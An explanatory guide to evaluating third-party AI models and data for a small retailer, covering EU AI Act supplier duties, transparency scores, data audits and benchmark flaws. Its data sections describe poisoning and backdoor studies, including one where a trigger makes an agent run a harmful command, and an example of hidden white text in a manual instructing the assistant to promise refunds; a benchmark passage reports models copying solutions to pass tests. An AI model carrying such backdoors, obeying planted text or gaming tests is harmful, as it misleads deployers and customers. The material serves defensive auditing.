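In Europe, companies will be able to use harmonised standards to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU's standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and authorities presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. The standards for the Act are late. The law firm CMS lists delayed standards and guidance among the reasons the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

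US banks have had guidance on models, including bought ones, since 2011. Under it, banks were expected to obtain test results and stated limitations from vendors and to validate the model for their own use, which is close to what the shop is trying to do. Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new version, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), still has a part on vendor models but is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

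The revision also excludes generative AI and agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it applies to a bought credit-scoring model but not to a bank's version of the shop's assistant. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage such tools under their general risk rules, and the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

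| Document | Kind | What it examines | Evidence it calls for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | An organisation | Policies, risk assessments, audits | In use, voluntary |
| European harmonised standards | Both | High-risk systems and the firms that make them | Documents and tests tied to the law's requirements | Delayed |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Measurement | An automated test of a language model or agent | Stated objective, test settings, uncertainty, qualified claims | Draft of January 2026, voluntary |
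| International network's guidance | Measurement | An automated test of a language model | Stated objective, test settings, log of changes | Published July 2026, voluntary |
| US bank guidance | Risk management for one sector | A bank's use of a model, excluding generative AI and agents | Validation, monitoring, oversight of vendors | Revised April 2026, not enforceable |

Definitions of risk differ too. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A supplier's "risk assessment" under ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore largely concern the supplier's own objectives. The Princeton researchers found that NIST's AI 800-2 draft concentrates on capability, although NIST's 2023 framework makes reliability, the ability to perform without failure for a given time under given conditions, a foundation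 of trustworthy AI.

### What suppliers must disclose under EU law

If the shop trades in the EU, it is the "provider" of an AI system under the AI Act, because it builds the assistant and runs it under its own name. It therefore has a right to some information from the company that makes its model.

Under Article 53(1)(b), makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that intend to build on them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents:

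- the intended tasks and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters (weights)
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- information on the training, testing and validation data, including their type and origin

The list doesn't include test results. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, those belong in a separate file that the model's maker must give to the authorities when they ask. The shop can still argue that it needs failure rates, because the same article requires documentation that gives a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, which is hard to do without them. Makers of models with published weights and a free licence are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

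Article 25(4) goes further but applies only to high-risk systems. The maker of such a system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. A returns assistant is not high-risk. If the shop used the same model and filter to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk, and both suppliers would need a written agreement with the shop. The gateway's volunteers would not need one, because the article exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish model cards.

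The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed the EU AI Act's wording and dates. The European Commission's *Article 25* now names AI models in paragraph 4. Under paragraph 2, when a firm turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original maker must now provide technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The maker is exempt if it clearly stated that the system was not to become high-risk, so one line in the terms of service may be enough.

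| Duty | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Maker of a general-purpose model informs firms building on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(2) and 25(4), stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment | Original maker or component supplier informs the high-risk system's maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25(2) and 25(4), AI in regulated products such as machinery | The same | 2 August 2028 |

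Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates cover the part of the Act containing Article 25. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the later date for products. Before the Omnibus, the rules would have applied to the stand-alone uses from August 2026.

Article 25(4) leaves the contents of the agreement largely open. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that a supplier should at least share all compliance-relevant information that the system's maker cannot reasonably find out for itself. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the system's maker could ask about it, so the job-ranking shop could ask a great deal about the model but very little about the server.

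Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms. He argues that a web service may not even know that an AI agent is calling it. This is a fair point about web services, but it could also let an important model supplier avoid the duty with a standard clause. Schnurr tries to prevent this by ignoring the clause where the supplier has a contract for the system and knowingly accepted the use. (His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

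### What suppliers disclose in practice

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may be because the team made several criteria harder, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

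Of the 100 criteria, 36 concern what happens after release: who uses the model and for what, which uses the company forbids, what protections it offers outside developers, and whether it reports misuse. Companies were fairly open about their usage policies. Those that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher overall, mostly because they disclosed more in this area. But data on actual use and its effects were among the least transparent topics in the index, along with training data and computing power. The shop can usually find out what its supplier forbids, but seldom how the model has performed for other retailers.

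Disclosure varies widely between suppliers. IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78, while a middle group including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 36. Companies that publish their models' weights may disclose little else, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score doesn't mean that its model is safer or better. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index did considerably better.

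### Would one standard help?

The case for a single standard is strongest for small deployers. A large bank can refuse to sign until a supplier answers its questions, but a small shop gets only what is on the website, because a supplier with thousands of small customers won't write a separate report for each. If every supplier had to publish the same results, the shop would get the same information as the bank for free, and could compare two filters without checking whether their makers define "blocked" the same way.

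In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that applies common data, metrics and scoring to different companies' models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers cannot see the test data, so they can't train their models on it. The programme begins with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet help a business such as a kettle shop.

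The argument against a common standard is that the risks depend on how a system is used. NIST (2026) noted, when announcing its August draft framework for testing AI systems, that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between applications. The framework helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because a test no longer separates the best models once they all score near the top, and suppliers who know the test can tune their models to it. A standard pass mark would be even worse, since an error rate that is tolerable in a shop may be unacceptable in a clinic.

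These objections apply to a common test or pass mark, but much less to a common way of reporting. A shared minimum standard for reporting could require every supplier to answer the questions about version, harness, data, testers and omissions in the same form, and to publish raw counts instead of a single percentage. Suppliers would report the attempts and successes for each type of request and each run, and the share of attackers who had succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts. The shop could then pick out the requests that resemble its own and calculate its own rates from them.

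Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, and suppliers may object that performance data are commercially sensitive. A supplier could therefore publish the counts, which don't reveal the questions, and show the transcripts only under a confidentiality agreement, as Schnurr would do with information on test procedures. The European Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms under Article 25(4) and could include such a form in them. NIST has also chosen the documentation of models and datasets as one of the first two topics for its early drafts of AI standards.

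Until then, the manager can send her questions to each supplier and enter the answers beside the component on her list. If the model's supplier won't say how many attempts the 1 per cent is based on, she writes "unknown" and has her own staff try to get the assistant to give them a discount.

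## Testing data made by someone else

The shop uses, or plans to use, outside data in three ways. Its database retrieves passages from the appliance makers' manuals. Its manager wants to buy a set of retail questions with reference answers to test the assistant. Its programmer plans to fine-tune a small model on 50,000 labelled messages from a data company to sort incoming messages into deliveries, returns, faults and complaints.

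The damage an error does depends on where the error is. An error in training data becomes part of the model's weights, and the shop may have to train the model again to remove it. The assistant can repeat an error in a retrieved manual directly to a customer, but the shop can delete the page the same day. An error in test data doesn't change the assistant, but it misleads the manager about how well the assistant works.

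In all three cases the shop first checks the data's origin and licence. It then looks for errors and duplicates, checks how well the data covers its own customers, and looks for tampering. This order saves work because the shop doesn't spend time counting wrong labels in data it isn't allowed to use.

### Data for training

The programmer first asks the data company where the messages came from, who labelled them, and whether the licence allows training for commercial use. If another retailer's customers wrote the messages, they may contain names and addresses, and the company should be able to show that it had the right to sell the messages. If a language model wrote them, she needs the model's name and version, and should check whether the supplier's terms restrict training on the model's output.

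She then draws 400 messages at random from the whole file. Taking the first 400 would be easier, but companies often sort such files by date or source. Two members of staff label each message without seeing the company's label, and settle their disagreements afterwards. Suppose they find that 20 of the company's labels are wrong, a rate *p* of 5 per cent. With a sample of *n* messages, the simplest 95 per cent interval is

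*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.05 ± 0.021

The true rate therefore plausibly lies between 2.9 and 7.1 per cent, or between about 1,400 and 3,600 of the 50,000 messages. (Exact methods give 3.1 to 7.6 per cent.) The size of the file hardly affects this interval, and a random 400 from 50 million messages would give almost the same one. Small audits can therefore measure common errors with little work.

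One category can have a much higher error rate than the average. If eight of the 20 errors are among the 40 complaints in the sample, 20 per cent of the complaint labels are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. From only 40 complaints, the programmer can conclude only that the error rate for all complaints is probably between 9 and 36 per cent, so she samples more of them before deciding whether to pay for relabelling.

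The interval also assumes that the checkers catch every error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image datasets, the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that an annotator found. If the shop's staff missed the same share, the sample in which they found 20 errors would really contain about 30, and a larger sample would not correct this.

Duplicates are easier to find. Hashes identify exact copies, and a program that looks for long shared runs of words finds most near copies. A complaint that appears 300 times counts 300 times in training. If some copies are also in the messages set aside for testing, the model will seem better than it is.

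To check coverage, the programmer labels a few hundred of the shop's own recent messages and compares them with the bought ones by topic, language and length. The bought messages may come from a clothes retailer whose customers never report a fault, so they would lack fault reports even if every label were correct.

### Why the same audit misses poisoning

Data poisoning means placing material in training or reference data so that a model trained on it or reading it misbehaves. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents among ten million. Each random draw has a 1 in 40,000 chance of hitting one, so the chance that an audit of 400 misses them all is

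(1 − 250/10,000,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The auditors would have to read about 120,000 documents to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing even one bad document, and they would still have to recognise it. If they read 400 and find none, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of the documents are bad, which could still mean about 75,000 bad documents.

The number 250 comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were meant to make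 the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it immediately after pretraining, the first and largest round of training, before further training turns the model into an assistant.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

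The fine-tuning result is closer to what the shop is doing. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which the request contained a trigger and the model complied. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The programmer's file is small enough for her audit to be of some use. If 250 of the 50,000 messages were poisoned, a sample of 400 would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one, though it might look like any other message.

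The study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as misusing a tool, in pretraining. It also doesn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining text to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They then trained the models, which had up to 4 billion parameters, on clean data to act as assistants and agents. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text poisoned, they tested the largest model 32 times on each prompt. It ran the command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5 per cent with another. It almost never ran the command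 without a trigger, and it scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary capability tests.

So a serious behaviour can survive later training, but 0.1 per cent of the training data was roughly half a million documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the weaker trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. This effect is much weaker than the gibberish result, even though the run used ten times as many documents.

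*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. Of the web pages sampled, 3.4 per cent had comments. About 72 per cent of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed developers' filters for low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that planted comments would reach the training set through 0.13 per cent of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training set. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

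They also planted a preference for one company over a competitor. A shop selling several brands of kettle might care about this more than about gibberish. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models were more vulnerable. The results may differ because one team planted a general opinion and the other planted a response to a trigger. Neither team tested a model near the size of a leading commercial one.

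The shop can only ask about its supplier's pretraining data. For the data it buys, it can find out who could add records, compare the file's hash with one the seller sends separately, and look more closely at contributors nobody can identify.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The data company may have used a language model to write the 50,000 messages, because this is cheaper than collecting real ones. A model trained on such messages can pick up traits of the model that wrote them, even if the messages have nothing to do with those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) extends their work.

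Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and worked solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits. So did number sequences from a teacher fine-tuned to behave badly in general, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

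Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's preference can pass to a student model through ordinary language. They told the teacher to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that might have changed the meaning. Compared with a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, the student's preference rose by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, but by less than 4 for each of the three other animals. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18 points, when every sentence the teacher paraphrased insulted dolphins.

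In these experiments the teacher and the student were the same model before the researchers gave the teacher a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both derive from one model. One hypothesis is that a model's weights link outputs that seem unrelated, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same weights would have the same links, so learning those numbers would also make "owl" more likely. A different model would link the numbers to other outputs or to none.

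The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They used a strict filter that left only three-digit numbers and separators. Traits passed best when the addition was of intermediate size, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent when it had none.

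This makes subliminal learning look fragile, but it is still a problem for the shop. LoRA is popular because it needs little compute, and a shop usually gives its model the same standing instructions in training and in use. Cloud's most reliable results also came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A deliberate attacker may not need a shared model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack derived from subliminal learning that worked across different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data.

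The programmer therefore cannot establish that model-generated data is safe by reading it, even if she reads all 50,000 messages. She needs to know which model wrote them and what instructions it had. She can test that model for unwanted behaviour, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. She can also fine-tune a model from a different family, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. She should test for more than the trait she suspects, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can also pick up related traits. After fine-tuning, she still has to test the finished model, including for backdoors. If the company won't name the generating model, she could reasonably buy real messages instead.

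### Data the system retrieves

A retrieved document affects a reply only if the database finds it for that question. But the model doesn't have to be trained on the document, and one bad page is enough to affect a reply. The shop has far fewer documents than a training set contains, so it can run some checks on every document instead of a sample. The table shows how the checks apply to the shop's 1,200 manuals and its returns policy.

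| Check | What the shop does | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and licence | Downloads each manual from the manufacturer and confirms that it may show extracts to customers | A manual from a site that copies manuals without permission |
| Errors | Compares the text in the database with the original page | A table whose columns have merged, so that a descaling time appears beside the wrong kettle |
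| Duplicates | Searches for near copies and for several editions of one document | Last year's returns policy beside the new one |
| Coverage | Matches the manuals against the products on sale, and recent questions against the passages found | No manual for a toaster that accounts for a tenth of all questions |
| Tampering | Limits who can add documents, and reviews changes before they go live | A sentence addressed to the model instead of the customer |

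Checking a simple random sample of manuals is an inefficient way to find errors that affect customers, because they ask about a few products far more than the rest. If 60 of the 1,200 manuals supply most of the retrieved passages, staff can check the important pages of all 60 and sample the other manuals. Staff also check every passage on electrical faults and recalls, because a wrong safety instruction matters even if customers rarely ask about it.

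Duplicates do more harm here than in training. The gateway might pass the model only the five closest passages. If four of them are copies of one page, the model has only two different pages to work from. If the copies differ, as the old and new returns policies do, the model may use the wrong one. The shop can remove outdated versions from the database and keep them elsewhere for its records.

Hidden text makes tampering hard to notice. Someone could add a sentence in white letters to a white page of a manual, telling the assistant to promise refunds without a time limit. A person reading the page would not see the sentence, but the program that extracts the text would copy it into the database. Staff should therefore review the extracted text. When a manual is updated, a program can show them only what has changed. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that planted material in the memory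 or reference documents of AI agents, so the danger is not only theoretical.

### Test questions that the model has already seen

Test data can also be contaminated, which means that the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. The model's score then partly measures memorization. Public tests are the most exposed because developers train models on text from the web.

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, uses real bugs from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that leading models had been exposed to some of these problems.

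To find out whether models had already seen the test problems, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. On one task, the hidden tests required an option that the task description did not mention, and an OpenAI model recalled it from a project's release notes. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score.

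A faulty answer key can reveal contamination too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on tests of which meaning a word has in a sentence, explains that a model which has memorised the published key will keep giving the old answers after experts correct them, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a model that agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong labels the audit detected, while comparable models agreed with 38 per cent. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could tuning the model too closely to the test.

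Keeping questions private reduces the risk, but the buyer should still ask who has access. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but the 50 withheld questions are better evidence for comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

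The shop's manager can use a bought question set for practice and have her staff write another 200 questions that they never publish. She must send these questions to the hosted model to run them, so she checks whether the supplier may train on what customers send. She also removes any question that appears in the fine-tuning data, and keeps a hash of the question file so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

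The bought set may also have the wrong mix of topics for her shop. Suppose the assistant gets 95 per cent of delivery questions right and 80 per cent of returns questions. If four-fifths of the bought questions are about deliveries and the rest are about returns, it scores 92 per cent. If 60 per cent of the shop's own questions are about returns and the rest are about deliveries, the same accuracy on each topic gives 86 per cent. She can calculate this from the results for each topic, but it doesn't account for the other ways in which live questions differ from test ones.

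### Faulty answer keys

Even an uncontaminated test gives wrong scores if its answer key is wrong. In 2026, three well-known tests turned out to have many faulty items, though the percentages of faulty items have different denominators.

| Test | Items in the test | Items examined | Items found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that one model did not solve consistently | 82, or 59.4% of the 138 |
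| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | 286 that an automated filter had flagged | 200 (27.4% of the 731) in an AI-assisted review; 249 (34.1%) according to engineers |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The full set, in an AI-assisted review | 147 (42%), of which 135 corrected and 12 removed |

The 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, not of all 500 in the test. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the audit did not examine the other 362. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model did not reliably solve them in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than average to be faulty. In 49 of the faulty problems, the hidden tests required details such as a particular function name and rejected repairs that worked. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining seven had other faults.

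OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. The two estimates measure different things because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so lenient that they accept incomplete repairs.

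A high score does not prove that a test is sound. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If at least 27.4 per cent were broken, at most 72.6 per cent were sound, so the model must have passed some broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

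Reviewing a random sample of problems underestimates the error rate if the reviewers miss errors, and FrontierMath's reviewers evidently missed most of them. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, the second reviewers found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in the hardest tier, leaving 338 in total.

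A deployer can look for suspect items by comparing many models' answers. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a statistical version of this idea. Of the items it flagged, 81 per cent were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3 per cent of the others. It also found that new tests often copy items from old ones, including their errors, so two tests that agree may share the same mistakes.

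### How a wrong key changes a ranking

Suppose the manager compares two models on 200 questions. Eight reference answers give the old returns deadline of 60 days, but both models receive the new policy, which allows 30 days.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 192 questions with a correct key | 172 | 168 |
| Answer to the eight questions with a wrong key | 30 days | 60 days |
| Score with the wrong key | 172 of 200 (86%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
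| Score with the corrected key | 180 of 200 (90%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

If she used the uncorrected key, she would buy model B, which misleads customers about returns. Only 4 per cent of the key's answers were wrong, but correcting them shifted the gap between the models' scores by 8 percentage points, because A gained eight marks and B lost eight. In general, if a share *e* of the key is wrong, correcting it can shift the gap between two models' scores by up to 2*e*.

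Correcting faulty questions usually changes the ranking of models less than their scores, because models often get the same marks on those questions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting a sample of image labels left the order of models mostly intact. The rankings before and after had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means about one pair of models in 20 changed places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found larger changes among 16 agents that turn questions into database queries. One rose from 62 to 81 per cent after the corrections, while four others fell.

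Faulty questions are most likely to change rankings when a test is small or scores are close. In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired two of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, each worth 2.1 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that two versions of GPT-5.2 got both right, three other OpenAI entries got one, and no other model gained anything. A competitor 3 points ahead of either GPT-5.2 version would have fallen behind it, even though the competitor's own answers had not changed.

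A manager choosing between two models can have staff recheck every question the models answered differently, even if the answer key marks both wrong. Where the models gave the same answer, correcting the key affects both scores equally and cannot change which model is ahead. To estimate how often the higher-scoring model is right, she also needs a check of a random sample of the questions on which they agreed. If staff check only the answers marked wrong, they will find correct answers that the key rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted.

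## Testing a model made by someone else

A consultant tells the shop's manager that she could save money by replacing the hosted model with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The shop would download the weights and run the model on a rented server. Before agreeing, the manager wants to know whether the new model can do the job, whether it refuses what it should, and whether it contains anything hidden. She can investigate whether anything is hidden much further with the weights than through an API.

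### What weights allow that an API doesn't

| Task | With the weights | Through an API only |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model fixed during testing | Yes, by file hash | Only if the supplier does so |
| Reproduce published scores | Yes, with every setting visible | Yes, but some settings are hidden |
| Test refusals | The model alone, or with filters the deployer adds | The model and the supplier's filters together |
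| Observe the model's internal calculations | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune and test again | Yes | Only if the supplier sells fine-tuning |
| Search for hidden triggers | By scanning the model and by trying inputs | Only by trying inputs |

The deployer should test the model in the form it will use. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of this open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or another host may give different results, especially on security and refusals. A host can add filters that the downloaded files lack, so a deployer that hosts the model itself gets no such filters unless it adds them.

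### Reproducing a published result

The programmer first runs a test for which the model's developer has published a score. If her score is much lower, she has probably set something up wrongly, and any other results from that setup would be unreliable. Models answer with some randomness, so she runs the test several times and checks whether the published score falls within the spread of her scores.

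CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics. It used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. Small details of the setup affected the scores. The model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, probably because its instructions, harness and limits on text differ from theirs.

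A matching score shows that the model is running properly, but not that the developer chose a representative test. The programmer therefore next gives the model the shop's own tasks, including the 200 questions that staff wrote and never published. CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows how much results on a developer's chosen tests can differ from results on an evaluator's own.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

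In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and cybersecurity. One American model also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

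Most of the scores appear in a later evaluation by CAISI of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. They give the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (security) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
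| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST's main finding compares DeepSeek's best model with whichever American model did best on each test. An organization that wants to host its own model can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so its alternative among the American models tested is gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. DeepSeek's V3.1 did better than gpt-oss in programming, science and mathematics, but worse in security.

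The 2026 successor covers DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured model probably doesn't explain the gap.

| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
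|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outside parties | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | CAISI only | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | Public, built by CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

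V4 is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and far behind on the others. Contamination of the public tests may explain part of this. But V4 did badly on the security test, which is also public, so it may simply be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks.

To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical model that gives each AI model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability of success is

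*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI put the models' capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. A single score hides a model's particular strengths. For example, V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics despite scoring 199 points lower overall.

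Critics can object to both the framing and the design. In NIST's 2025 announcement, the US commerce secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The same evaluation counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with ordinary product testing. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, published by The Decoder, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It describes a widening gap between the two countries on CAISI's chart and contrasts this with an independent index from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap stays roughly constant. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months.

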